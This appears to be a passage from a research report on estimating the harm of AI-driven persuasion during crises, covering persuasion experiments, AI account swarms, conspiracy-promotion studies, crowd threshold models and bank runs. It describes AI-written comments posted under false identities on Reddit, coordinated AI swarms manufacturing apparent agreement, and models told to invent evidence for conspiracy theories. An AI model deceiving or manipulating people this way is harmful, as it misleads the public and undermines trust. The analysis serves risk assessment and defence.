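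Other differences would make persuasion cheaper in an emergency. Chen and colleagues used the effect after five weeks, because a voter has to stay persuaded until election day. In a fuel shortage, the immediate effect of 13 points matters instead, and using it lowers the chatbot's cost to between $18 and $28. Election campaigns also bid up the price of advertising. People who are milling may open a message that they would ignore in an ordinary week, though they will also see many others.

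A "persuaded voter" in this study is also someone who changes sides on a policy question in a survey, without having to do anything about it, whereas a damage estimate counts people who act. This evidence therefore doesn't support dividing an attacker's budget by $48 to estimate how many people would act. It is safer to estimate the three shares directly and use costs only to check whether the attacker could afford the assumed reach.

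### The dispute over missing effects

Several writers argue that attention is the main limit on AI persuasion. The Oxford researcher Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. Linch (2026), writing for Forethought in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, guesses that AI's persuasive ability, in a broad sense, is between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's. Linch accepts that AI out-persuades professionals in the laboratory but gives more weight to how little impact is visible outside it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes furthest and answers "no" to the question of whether persuasion in studies translates into persuasion in the world.

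Tadepalli's main evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Tadepalli reasons that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the advertisements had worked, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, also concludes that the advertisements did not work, though Republican strategists told her that campaigns are still learning how to use AI.

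This is a weak test. If the advertisements had persuaded one voter per $100, as Chen and colleagues assumed for conventional ones, they would have persuaded 1.9 million people, and recent midterms have drawn more than 100 million voters. Nobody could easily detect an effect of that size in the results, because polls can miss by several points for other reasons, as these did, and would already have counted anyone persuaded before the last interviews. The advertisements were also one-way messages, and the campaigns could have bought ordinary ones instead, so we can learn very little from the midterms about what AI added.

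*Scripps News poll* (Rafferty, 2026) describes a poll in which 43% of voters said AI advertisements had fooled them during the campaign. This suggests that many people saw such advertisements and paid some attention to them, but it doesn't show that anyone voted differently. The 43% also leaves out voters who never realized they had been fooled.

The evidence from text messages is better, because it measures exposure. Campaigns used chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations in a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, so chatbot capacity did not limit the number of conversations. Tadepalli quotes one campaign as saying that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If the chatbot reproduced the full laboratory effect and moved the voters who replied by 10 points on average, the effect across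 all targeted voters would be 0.17 points. A campaign could miss an effect that small, since a simple randomized trial would need about 1.4 million voters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The missing effects are good evidence that AI persuasion does not already move whole electorates by several points, since a shift of that size would probably have shown up somewhere, but they are poor evidence that AI fails to persuade the people who engage with it. At an effective exposure of 0.35%, the AI-attributable multiplier is close to 1 whether or not AI persuades those people. Their response would matter a great deal if an emergency led a large part of the public to start talking to chatbots.

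Linch describes one case in which the effect held outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts that posted comments written by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds, compared with around the 78th for the model in OpenAI's own tests, where contractors rated the arguments. The researchers' accounts also used false identities, in one case that of a rape victim, which an ethics board would not normally allow. But people on that forum have volunteered their attention, so the case fits the view that attention is the limiting factor.

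The evidence on covert influence operations is harder to interpret. Tadepalli points out that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. But OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, and it is least likely to catch the ones that work by staying hidden.

### Swarms and manufactured agreement

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a way AI could influence people without their agreeing to a conversation. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little human oversight. People would see many seemingly unconnected users expressing the same view in discussions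 they already read. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to what their peers appear to think more than to evidence, so this false agreement could persuade where a single message would not.

Schroeder and colleagues make this claim conditionally and distinguish it from what researchers have documented. The best-measured precedent they cite suggests otherwise. In the 2016 Russian operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI would remove.

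Removing those limits would not necessarily widen the audience. If 1% of users saw 70% of the content, the average person in that group saw about 230 times as much as the average person outside it, so posting ten times as much could mostly have shown the same people ten times as many posts. To widen its audience, a swarm would have to reach different people. Schroeder and colleagues think it could, by mapping social networks and joining communities that earlier botnets never entered. They and the skeptics mainly disagree about whether this would work at scale, and no public experiment has tested it. Tadepalli doubts that the hundreds of fake accounts recently found arguing for Nvidia's right to sell chips to China changed any minds, but he has not measured their effect. Skeptics often quote the cost figures from Chen and colleagues, who also say that flooding social media may prove more cost-effective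 than the chatbots they tested.

Some forces also work against a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that users who suspect a feed is full of AI posts may retreat to verified accounts and established news outlets. Platforms have mixed incentives, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, but a mass departure of users would destroy that revenue.

An assessor can model a swarm as a separate scenario in which higher shares of people receive and attend to the message, and perhaps Δp is higher too. The comparison case should include any fake accounts the attacker could run without AI. In a crisis that lasts hours, a swarm would have little time to gain a new audience, so its reach would depend mostly on the audience its accounts had before the attack.

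### Corrections and accurate answers

In most persuasion experiments, participants hear no rebuttal after talking to the AI system. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the effect of adding one. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. These participants' belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

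The correction came immediately, reached everyone, and answered the particular claims each person had heard. In an emergency, how much a correction helps depends on its own effective exposure, and it has to arrive before people act, since a driver who has already filled her tank can't undo it. If a correction that fully reverses the persuasion reaches 30% of the newly persuaded drivers in time, the 2,000 extra acts in the fuel case fall to 1,400. If it arrives a day late, the total stays at 2,000. Beaty cites research that crowd-sourced fact-checks often arrive after a post has peaked, and recommends warning people about common fakes before hurricane or wildfire season begins.

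Costello and colleagues also found that people were more careful about what they would share than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. The proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 points after a model argued against it and rose by at most 8.8 points after a model promoted it. None of the increases was statistically clear. If this holds for real posts, the people a false message convinces will spread it less than its effect on belief would suggest. People may be less careful when they think they are warning their families, but the experiment didn't test this.

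When the researchers told four leading models to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence, three raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and lowered belief by 14 points. An attacker would presumably use a model that complies, so one developer's safeguards do little to reduce Δp, but the attacker doesn't choose which chatbots the public consults.

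Those chatbots could reduce the harm. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with people who believed conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to a model lowered belief in the person's own theory by about 7 points in both cases, compared with a chat about something else. It also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a written list of the known facts did, so the conversation was more effective than an official fact sheet would have been. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on urging caution until more was known. That is encouraging for emergencies, when facts are also scarce. However, the experiments began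 three days after one event and six days after the other, and they measured beliefs rather than behavior.

In the fuel case, suppose that 30% of the 50,000 drivers who would refuel early on the news alone first ask a chatbot about the shortage. The chatbot correctly tells them that stations have enough fuel for two days of ordinary driving, and one in five decides to wait. That prevents 3,000 early fill-ups, while the attacker's AI campaign adds 2,500. Total harm is $19.9 million, compared with $20 million without the chatbots or the campaign, so AI reduces harm overall and the ratio is 0.995. To measure only the effect of the attacker's AI, an assessor would keep the helpful chatbots in both cases and compare $19.9 million with $19.4 million, which gives a ratio of 1.026. Both ratios are correct for their respective comparisons, so an estimate has to specify which comparison it makes.

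An accurate chatbot won't necessarily calm people. If the stations really are about to run dry, the truth may send more drivers to the pumps. If the chatbot is wrong, as Grok was about the tsunami alerts, it can mislead people just as an attacker would, and reach an audience that no attacker could buy. Beaty also warns of the "liar's dividend", where people may dismiss a genuine warning because they know that fakes are common. A campaign to make the public more skeptical could have the same effect.

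### Who holds the data

Companies already record most of what an assessor would need to measure exposure.

| Quantity | Records that would measure it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Share who receive the message | Number of different people in the affected area whose screens displayed it, including copies | Social media platforms, sellers of advertising |
| Share who attend to it | Viewing time, clicks and replies | Platforms; for chatbot conversations, whoever runs the chatbot |
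| Share who do so in time | Time of each view, set against the time of purchases or departures | Platforms, plus fuel retailers, banks or road authorities |
| Reach of corrections | Whether the same people saw a correction, and when | Platforms, broadcasters, emergency agencies |
| Effect of chatbots people already use | How many people asked about the emergency, when, and what answer they got | AI developers |

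No single company can follow a false claim across all the services people use. A resident may see a false post on one platform, ask another company's chatbot about it and forward it through an encrypted messaging service whose operator can't read it. If the attacker runs an openly available model on private computers, only the attacker has records of the conversations. Linking the remaining records person by person would raise serious privacy problems, but counts by district and hour would be enough for most estimates.

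Schroeder and colleagues propose that regulators require platforms to monitor continuously for coordinated accounts and open the results to public audit. They doubt that voluntary measures will be enough. Beaty points to the EU's Digital Services Act, whose crisis mechanism can require large platforms to change their recommendation systems and promote official information. If platforms also published when each change took effect and how many people in the area saw the false and official messages before and after it, researchers could estimate the reach of both.

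Without such records, outsiders mostly have to rely on public view counts. A count of five million views means at most five million people saw that copy of the video. It doesn't show that anyone on the threatened coast saw it, because all the viewers could have been elsewhere.

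## From individual acts to crowd behavior

In the fuel case, the attacker's messages lead 2,000 drivers to refuel early when they would otherwise have waited. That figure is calculated as if each driver decided alone. But drivers also see the queue at the nearest station, hear from relatives and guess what others will do, so those 2,000 decisions could prompt thousands more, or almost none.

The experiments that supply Δp can't show which, because their participants sat alone in front of a screen. Researchers keep participants apart because they can attribute a difference between two groups to a message only if treating one person doesn't change what another person does. But this separation also removes the influence people have on each other, which turns individual decisions into crowd behavior.

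### The follow-on rate

When people act without noticing one another, their acts add up. If 2,000 people each give £1 to a charity in private, the charity gets £2,000, and the follow-on rate, R, is zero. When people do notice, the total number of acts is the initial number divided by (1 − R), which is 2 times the initial number if R is 0.5, 10 times if it is 0.9 and 20 times if it is 0.95.

An assessor who puts R at 0.95 when it is really 0.9 therefore doubles the estimate, just as she would by doubling Δp. The same 0.05 error hardly matters when R is low, since moving R from 0.2 to 0.25 raises the estimate by only 7%.

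A more precise laboratory result would do little to narrow the estimate of total acts. An experiment with 10,000 people in each group could measure a rise from 4% to 6% to within about 0.6 percentage points either way, so the top of the range for the rise, Δp, would be 1.9 times the bottom. But if the assessor knows only that R is between 0.85 and 0.95, the top of the range for total acts is three times the bottom, even if Δp is exactly right. Nobody appears to have measured R even that closely in a real crisis.

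The formula also assumes that imitation has unlimited time. If each round takes six hours, a two-day shortage allows eight rounds.

| R | Total acts per initial act, with unlimited time | Total acts per initial act, after eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 7.4 |
| 1.1 | No limit | 13.6 |

With a deadline, the estimate is less sensitive to R, and even values above 1 give a finite answer. But the assessor has to know how long a round takes, which may be minutes if drivers react to a queue they can see, or a day if they wait for a relative's phone call.

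R also applies to drivers who react to the news rather than to the attacker. Suppose the news alone would send 40,000 drivers to refuel early before any imitation. With R at 0.2, imitation raises that number to the 50,000 used in the fuel case. With R at 0.9, it raises the number to 400,000 and the attacker's 2,000 drivers to 20,000. At $200 per fill-up, total harm is $94 million with the AI campaign and $90 million without it, so the AI-attributable multiplier is 1.04. An assessor who raised R only for the attacker's drivers and left the others at 50,000 would get 1.2. Leaving them at 50,000 would be correct only if that number came from records of a similar incident, because such records already include imitation.

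### Why averages don't determine the outcome

Using a constant R assumes that everyone responds to others in the same way. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, instead gives each person a *threshold*, the number or share of others who must act before that person will join in. He imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

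If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the window still breaks, but the riot ends with one rioter because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51.

An experimenter who tested these people one at a time could not tell the two crowds apart, because in both only the person with threshold 0 acts when alone. Suppose a persuasive message then makes the person with threshold 50 willing to act first. The message raises the number who act in the laboratory from 1 to 2 for both crowds, but in the square it adds 99 rioters to one crowd and none to the other.

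| Crowd | Act when tested alone | Act together | Act together after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

In this model, R is the number of people whose thresholds the next act reaches. R is exactly 1 throughout the first crowd, so removing one person can stop the riot.

Bell-shaped distributions can produce jumps too. Granovetter considers 100 people whose thresholds average 25. As the standard deviation of the thresholds increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. The same calculation gives about 4 rioters at a standard deviation of 12 and practically everyone at 12.5, although the share of people who would act alone rises only from 1.9% to 2.3%. A laboratory would need tens of thousands of participants to detect that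 difference.

R is not constant in such a crowd either. With a standard deviation of 12, one more act prompts about 0.7 others when 4 people are rioting, but would prompt more than 3 if 25 people were rioting. An R estimated at the start of a panic could therefore be far too low for the middle of it.

Past panics are also an uncertain guide, because two towns with identical populations could have very different histories by chance. Granovetter supposes that crowds of 100 gather at random from a city whose residents' thresholds are evenly spread from 0 to 99. About half of these crowds would end with one rioter or none, because they happened to include nobody with a threshold of 0 or nobody with a threshold of 1.

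These examples probably exaggerate how much depends on one person. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) replaced fixed thresholds with probabilities, so that people sometimes act a little before or after the crowd reaches their threshold. A small amount of this randomness removed most of the unpredictability, presumably because somebody usually acts early enough to fill a gap between thresholds. Randomness could also set off crowds that had no natural instigator, and both effects were stronger in larger groups. The behavior of a million drivers in a region is therefore unlikely to depend on one driver's threshold. But Macy and Evtushenko agree with Granovetter that a crowd can get stuck at a level of participation that doesn't match its members' preferences, so an assessor still needs to know how thresholds are distributed.

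### Sensible reasons to follow a crowd

Granovetter takes people's thresholds as given, but economists who study bank runs explain why a sensible person might have a threshold. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) models a bank that puts deposits into long-term investments but lets depositors withdraw at any time.

Suppose 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank's investments will pay $150 if held to the end, but only $100 if the bank has to cash them in early. The bank promises $1.10 to anyone who withdraws early, and those who wait share what remains. If only the 20 people who need cash withdraw early, the bank pays them $22, the other $78 grows to $117, and the 80 who waited get $1.46 each, so waiting is better. If all 100 try to withdraw early, the bank runs out of money after about 90 of them, and anyone who waited would get nothing. Withdrawing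 becomes the better choice once 73 people do it, because those who wait would then get less than $1.10.

Both outcomes are *equilibria*, meaning nobody can do better by changing only their own decision. A run can therefore ruin a healthy bank, and depositors can reasonably join it without believing anything false about the bank, as long as they expect others to withdraw. Diamond and Dybvig write that the change in expectations behind a run "could depend on almost anything".

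A driver may know that fuel stations have enough for ordinary driving and still fill up early because she expects other drivers to empty them. Researchers who measured only whether a message changed people's beliefs about the fuel supply would miss this motive. They would also have to ask participants what they expect other people to do.

Diamond and Dybvig's model doesn't show how likely a run is. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, get a single answer by changing what depositors know. In their model, the bank's prospects vary, and each depositor privately receives a slightly inaccurate signal of them. Economists call models of this kind *global games*. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used the approach in 1998 to study speculative attacks on currencies.

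A depositor with a terrible signal about the bank's prospects withdraws whatever others do. Someone with a slightly better signal knows that many others probably have terrible ones, so she withdraws too, and so does the next person up. Similarly, a depositor with an excellent signal waits, and so does someone whose signal is nearly as good. The two chains of reasoning meet at one critical level. Goldstein and Pauzner show that a run happens if and only if the bank's prospects are below that level. The run is often still a panic, because many of those who withdraw would have waited if they had expected others to wait.

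The model contains no attacker, but it suggests that the effect of a false message would depend heavily on how close a bank or a fuel network already is to the critical level. A message that makes things look slightly worse should do almost nothing if the bank or network is far above that level, but it could start a run if the bank or network is just above it. An average effect across the two cases would therefore not be a good estimate for either.

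### What happened in March 2023

On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank the next day, and the chairman of the US House Financial Services Committee called the episode "the first Twitter fueled bank run".

Economists have since tested that description on other banks. Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, found that banks with high exposure to Twitter before the crisis lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during it. Twitter exposure also made the usual weaknesses more dangerous and predicted larger deposit outflows over the quarter. During the run, heavy Twitter attention predicted stock losses over the following hours, but a negative tone in tweets did not make the usual risks worse. This fits the idea that depositors were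 watching how many others were paying attention to a bank. However, people also tweet more about banks that are already in trouble.

Stock prices are an imperfect substitute for withdrawals, which Cookson and colleagues could not observe hour by hour. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, could, because they had confidential records of payments between banks. They identified 22 banks with a run by looking for days when a bank's net outflow was more than five standard deviations above normal. Only nine of the 30 banks whose stock fell by more than 20% were among those 22, so an assessor who inferred runs from stock prices would have been wrong about most of the 30.

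A small number of very large depositors drove these runs. The value of outgoing payments rose much more than their number, and Cipriani and colleagues saw almost no sign of a run by ordinary savers. This is a problem for any estimate that multiplies a population by an average effect, because one transfer of $50 million takes as much money out of a bank as 10,000 withdrawals of $5,000. An effect measured on paid survey participants is very weak evidence of how a few hundred corporate treasurers would behave, since they may have better information and much more to lose.

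Weak banks were more likely to have a run, but many banks avoided one despite having worse balance sheets than banks that didn't. Having publicly traded stock was a strong predictor of a run, which suggests that depositors coordinated on information that everyone could see. On Friday 10 March, outflows were concentrated in the hours after regulators announced Silicon Valley Bank's failure. In the June 2026 revision of their paper, Cipriani and colleagues list coordination through public signals among the causes of the runs. However, R can't be estimated from this evidence, because depositors who all react to one announcement may not be imitating anyone.

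The pattern may not be limited to crises. In *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times*, Gam, Liu and Xu (2026) studied deposits at American banks from 2009 to 2022. After poor results, non-core deposits, the less stable part of a bank's funding, were 74% more sensitive to profitability at the third of banks with the most Twitter attention than at the third with the least. Attention made no such difference when profits were better than normal, or for core deposits, which insurance mostly protects. Twitter attention seems to amplify bad news rather than start runs by itself.

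To check that attention was the cause, Gam and colleagues used Twitter's doubling of the tweet length limit in November 2017. After the change, banks that had received little attention got about 38% more tweets, and the sensitivity of their non-core deposits more than doubled. In the researchers' main data, a roughly sixfold increase in tweets goes with 50% more sensitivity, so a 38% increase should have added only about 9%. Something else probably changed at those banks as well.

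None of these studies involved AI persuasion. They show that public attention and withdrawals are correlated at vulnerable banks, but they don't measure how many withdrawals an attacker's messages would add.

### A simulation with language-model depositors

A simulation can vary social influence while keeping everything else fixed, which is impossible with historical events. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, simulated Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic Bank and a safer regional bank, each with 50 depositors. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, played the depositors rather than an attacker. In each round, it received a description of one depositor's situation, including the bank's finances, the share of people who had withdrawn in the previous round and posts from that depositor's contacts. It then chose whether the depositor would withdraw or stay, and could write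 a post.

Rajan and Ruaño ran 4,900 simulations with different settings. One setting, the *spillover rate* (a different quantity from R), controlled how strongly news of trouble at Silicon Valley Bank affected First Republic. They report a tipping point near 0.10. First Republic survived most simulations below that rate and failed in most above it. They found the same tipping point when they replaced the language model with simple rules.

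Their more detailed results are less consistent. With customer overlap and online networks at the levels they had estimated from Twitter data, First Republic failed in 65% of simulations even when the spillover rate was zero. At a rate of 0.15, which is above the supposed tipping point, it failed in 35% to 55%, depending on the other settings. Each percentage comes from only 20 simulations, so chance alone could move it by about 20 points in either direction.

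The finding that causes combine is more useful than the number 0.10. First Republic failed in 20% of simulations when the banks were linked only by customers with accounts at both, and in 5% when depositors influenced others only through their online networks. With both channels, it failed in 65%. An assessor who tested each channel separately would have concluded that neither was very dangerous.

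The simulation can't show how strongly real people influence one another, because the researchers partly wrote that influence into the prompt. In the single-bank version, they told the language model that a depositor is more likely to withdraw if neighbors are worried or if many people withdrew in the last round. They checked the model's choices against only one laboratory experiment, where the choices followed the general pattern of human behavior but varied less. They describe the work as a proof of concept and "not a calibrated forecast". However, the simulation lets each depositor respond to the others, unlike estimates that take withdrawal rates from surveys.

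### What slows a crowd down

Queues can both attract and deter people. Passing drivers who see a short queue at a filling station can infer that others are worried, which raises R. A two-hour queue gives the same warning, but the wait makes some drivers give up, which lowers R. Queues now do little to slow bank runs. *Anatomy of the Bank Runs in March 2023* (2024), by Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, contrasts the lines of depositors in photographs from the Great Depression with today's electronic transfers. Wire transfers already allowed the largest depositors to make fast, large runs in 1984, before social media existed.

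Officials can also remove the reason to run, which doesn't require persuading people that a rumor is false. Diamond and Dybvig analyze two ways to do this. If the bank in the example stops all payments after 20 early withdrawals, everyone else knows that $78 will stay invested and that waiting will pay $1.46, even if others try to withdraw. Deposit insurance also makes it safe to wait. A purchase limit at filling stations might work the same way by assuring drivers that others can't empty the tanks.

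Government guarantees don't always stop bank runs quickly. On Sunday 12 March 2023, the US government guaranteed all deposits at the two failed banks, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. Cipriani and colleagues still found runs at 19 banks on the Monday. Money left throughout the day rather than in a burst of transfers arranged over the weekend. The guarantee formally covered only the two failed banks, so large depositors elsewhere may have had good reason to stay worried. The guarantee may also have prevented a slower run by ordinary savers, which the payment records can't rule out.

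Saturation stops a crowd even if nobody intervenes. Drivers who have just filled their tanks can't do it again, so R falls in proportion to the share of people who have not yet acted. If 70% of drivers refuel because of the news, an R that started at 0.9 drops to 0.27, and each of the attacker's initial acts leads to a total of 1.4 acts instead of 10. For the same reason, an R that starts above 1 does not mean that everyone will act. In the standard epidemic model, in which people mix at random, an epidemic with a starting R of 1.1 affects about 18% of the population, and one with a starting R of 1.5 affects about 58%.

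### The reflection problem

Records of past crises show who acted and when, but rarely why. If half the drivers on a street refuel early on the same morning, they may have copied one another, or they may have heard the same radio report or have similar jobs that require a car. Only copying contributes to R. The economist Charles Manski called this difficulty the *reflection problem* in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), because someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together can't tell from the movements alone which one causes the other.

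Suppose 10% of a town's drivers refuel early. That total could mean that all of them reacted to the news and R is zero, that 5% reacted to the news and R is 0.5, or that 1% did and R is 0.9. But if a message persuades another 1% of drivers, the total rises by 1 point in the first case, 2 in the second and 10 in the third.

Timing can help a little in telling whether people are reacting to the same news or copying each other. A sudden jump after an announcement, such as the outflows on 10 March 2023, suggests shared news, while a gradual spread from one neighborhood to the next looks more like copying. However, news also reaches people at different times, and people can now copy each other almost instantly.

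### Randomizing the share of a community

Researchers can get around the reflection problem by creating the initial acts themselves. They first randomly assign each community a share of residents to treat, such as none, a quarter, half or three-quarters. They then randomly choose which residents receive the message. Comparing untreated people in treated communities with people in untreated communities shows the influence of others, because the two groups differ only in what those around them received.

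The table shows the results such an experiment would produce if a message raised the share of people who act by 2 percentage points, R were 0.5, and imitation spread evenly through each community.

| Share treated | Increase among treated people | Increase among untreated people | Increase in the whole community |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 points | 0 points |
| 25% | 2.5 points | 0.5 points | 1 point |
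| 50% | 3 points | 1 point | 2 points |
| 75% | 3.5 points | 1.5 points | 3 points |

Treated and untreated people differ by 2 points in every treated community. A researcher who compared only neighbors would conclude that treating half of a community raises its overall rate by 1 point, when it really raises it by 2. If people had thresholds like those in Granovetter's model, the last column might stay flat and then jump between two of the shares, a pattern that no experiment on isolated individuals could detect.

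Economists have used this design for other questions. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues randomly varied the share of young job seekers offered help finding work, from none to all, across 235 French areas. Those offered help were more likely to find a stable job, but partly at the expense of others nearby. In a fuel shortage, some purchases could similarly prevent others, with early drivers emptying a station before later ones arrive.

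For AI persuasion, researchers could apply the design to a harmless and visible act, such as signing a local petition with a public count of signatures, and give some communities a human-written message for comparison. The main drawback is that the study would have to be large, because people in the same community resemble one another and each additional resident adds less information. With 1,000 people in each of 100 communities, even a correlation of 0.01 between residents of the same community would make the 100,000 participants about as informative as 9,100 independent ones. The study would also estimate R for petitions in calm conditions, and applying that estimate to a fuel panic would require the same kind of extrapolation as applying Δp.

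## From crowd behavior to damage

Real damage is rarely proportional to the number of people who act, although the fuel case first assumed that every early fill-up costs the region $200. Filling stations, hospitals and power grids keep spare capacity, which absorbs extra demand with little damage until it runs out and damage begins to rise steeply.

Suppose the region's stations can handle 51,000 early fill-ups, and each one beyond that costs $2,000 in missed shifts and canceled deliveries. As before, the direct harm is $10 million and the attacker's AI campaign adds 2,500 fill-ups.

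| Early fill-ups without the AI campaign | Harm without it | Harm with it | Added harm | AI-attributable multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | $10 million | $10 million | None | 1 |
| 50,000 | $10 million | $13 million | $3 million | 1.3 |
| 51,000 | $10 million | $15 million | $5 million | 1.5 |
| 60,000 | $28 million | $33 million | $5 million | 1.18 |
| 100,000 | $108 million | $113 million | $5 million | 1.05 |

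The campaign persuades the same number of drivers in every row, but it does no harm in the first row and raises total harm by half in the third. In later rows the added harm stays at $5 million, but the multiplier falls because the damage without the campaign keeps growing. The multiplier is largest when the public's ordinary reaction has just used up the spare capacity. If B is really 45,000 instead of 50,000, a 10% error, the multiplier drops from 1.3 to 1.

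Damage can also grow before a system reaches its limit. In the simplest model of a queue, with one pump and cars arriving at random, the average time at the station is the time to fill a tank divided by the share of capacity still free. If filling a tank takes five minutes, drivers spend an average of 10 minutes there when the pump is busy half the time, 50 minutes when it is busy 90% of the time, and 100 minutes at 95%. Damage eventually levels off, because extra drivers can't take more fuel once the station has run out.

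With a bent damage function, calculating harm from the average number of acts gives the wrong answer. If B is equally likely to be 40,000 or 60,000, harm without the campaign is either $10 million or $28 million, so expected harm is $19 million. Harm at the average B of 50,000 is only $10 million. The correct method is to calculate the harm for each plausible number of acts and then average the results.

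People also create capacity after an attack. Rose and Blomberg (2011), in *Total Economic Consequences of Terrorist Attacks*, report that the destruction of the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001 could have cost the businesses around it about $43 billion in lost output. But 95% of the more than 1,100 firms moved to other premises fairly quickly, and the loss was $12 billion. A damage function based only on the offices that survived would have overstated this loss more than threefold.

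### Why some events provoke larger reactions

The size of a public reaction depends only loosely on how much damage an event causes. In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the *social amplification of risk* framework to explain why. In their account, the media, institutions and cultural groups interpret news of an event as they pass it on. The public's reaction often depends most on what the event seems to reveal about future danger. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, many people concluded that nuclear power in general was unsafe.

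William Burns and Paul Slovic tested this idea by asking people about imaginary explosions, disease outbreaks and anthrax releases (summarized in Giesecke, Burns and colleagues, 2010, *Assessment of the Regional Economic Impacts of Catastrophic Events*). Terrorism raised perceived risk the most, followed by the type of hazard and negligent security. The number of deaths made little difference.

If that finding holds for behavior, the total behavioral multiplier can't be constant across attacks. Suppose the public's reaction costs $15 billion whether an attack does $1 billion or $5 billion of direct harm. The multiplier is 16 in the first case and 4 in the second.

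The framework gives a reason to take an attacker's messages seriously, because a false claim that more attacks are coming could make a minor incident look like the start of something worse. It lists the processes that may strengthen or weaken a reaction but has no equations for how strong each one is, so it is compatible with a multiplier of 10 and with one below 1. Burns and Slovic joined a group of economists who tried to estimate the missing quantities for one scenario.

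### A dirty bomb in Los Angeles

A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Giesecke and colleagues adapted a planning scenario from the US Department of Homeland Security in which such a bomb kills 180 people, seriously injures 270 and contaminates about 36 city blocks. They set the attack in Los Angeles's financial district, which produces about 2% of the county's output, and assumed that officials would close the district for 30 days.

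They calculated the consequences with a *computable general equilibrium* model of 436 industries in Los Angeles County. This type of model simulates an economy in which prices, wages and spending adjust to one another. They separated *resource loss*, the labor and output that the attack itself removes, from *behavioral effects*, which arise because people see the area as dangerous.

Resource loss came almost entirely from the closure. Thirty days without the district's output caused $1.4 billion in lost sales, which grew to a $1.87 billion loss of gross domestic product (GDP) as the effects spread through the county. Deaths and injuries added $27 million.

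The 2010 working paper based its behavioral effects on earlier research. The table shows how the economists turned that research into inputs, and the county's loss from each one in a typical later year, after businesses and residents had had time to move.

| Assumed reaction | Evidence behind it | Input to the model | GDP loss in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers want extra pay to work in the district | Pay differences between safer and riskier jobs | Required wages 0.25% higher | $41 million |
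| Investors want higher returns to put money there | Falls in property prices near disease clusters and hazardous waste | Required returns 20.2% higher | $2,941 million |
| Outside customers pay less for certain goods and services | Experiments on food safety, and losses in Sweden after the Chernobyl disaster | Willingness to pay 25% lower | $66 million |

The investors' reaction accounts for 96% of this loss. Without it, the yearly loss would be about $107 million instead of $3 billion. The economists guessed the size of this reaction indirectly, from the property studies. Those studies found price drops ranging from nothing to 36%, and one of them could not rule out an effect of zero. The economists chose 15%. They calculated that such a drop would reduce returns by about 2.4 percentage points, from an assumed 12%, and that investors would demand the difference as compensation.

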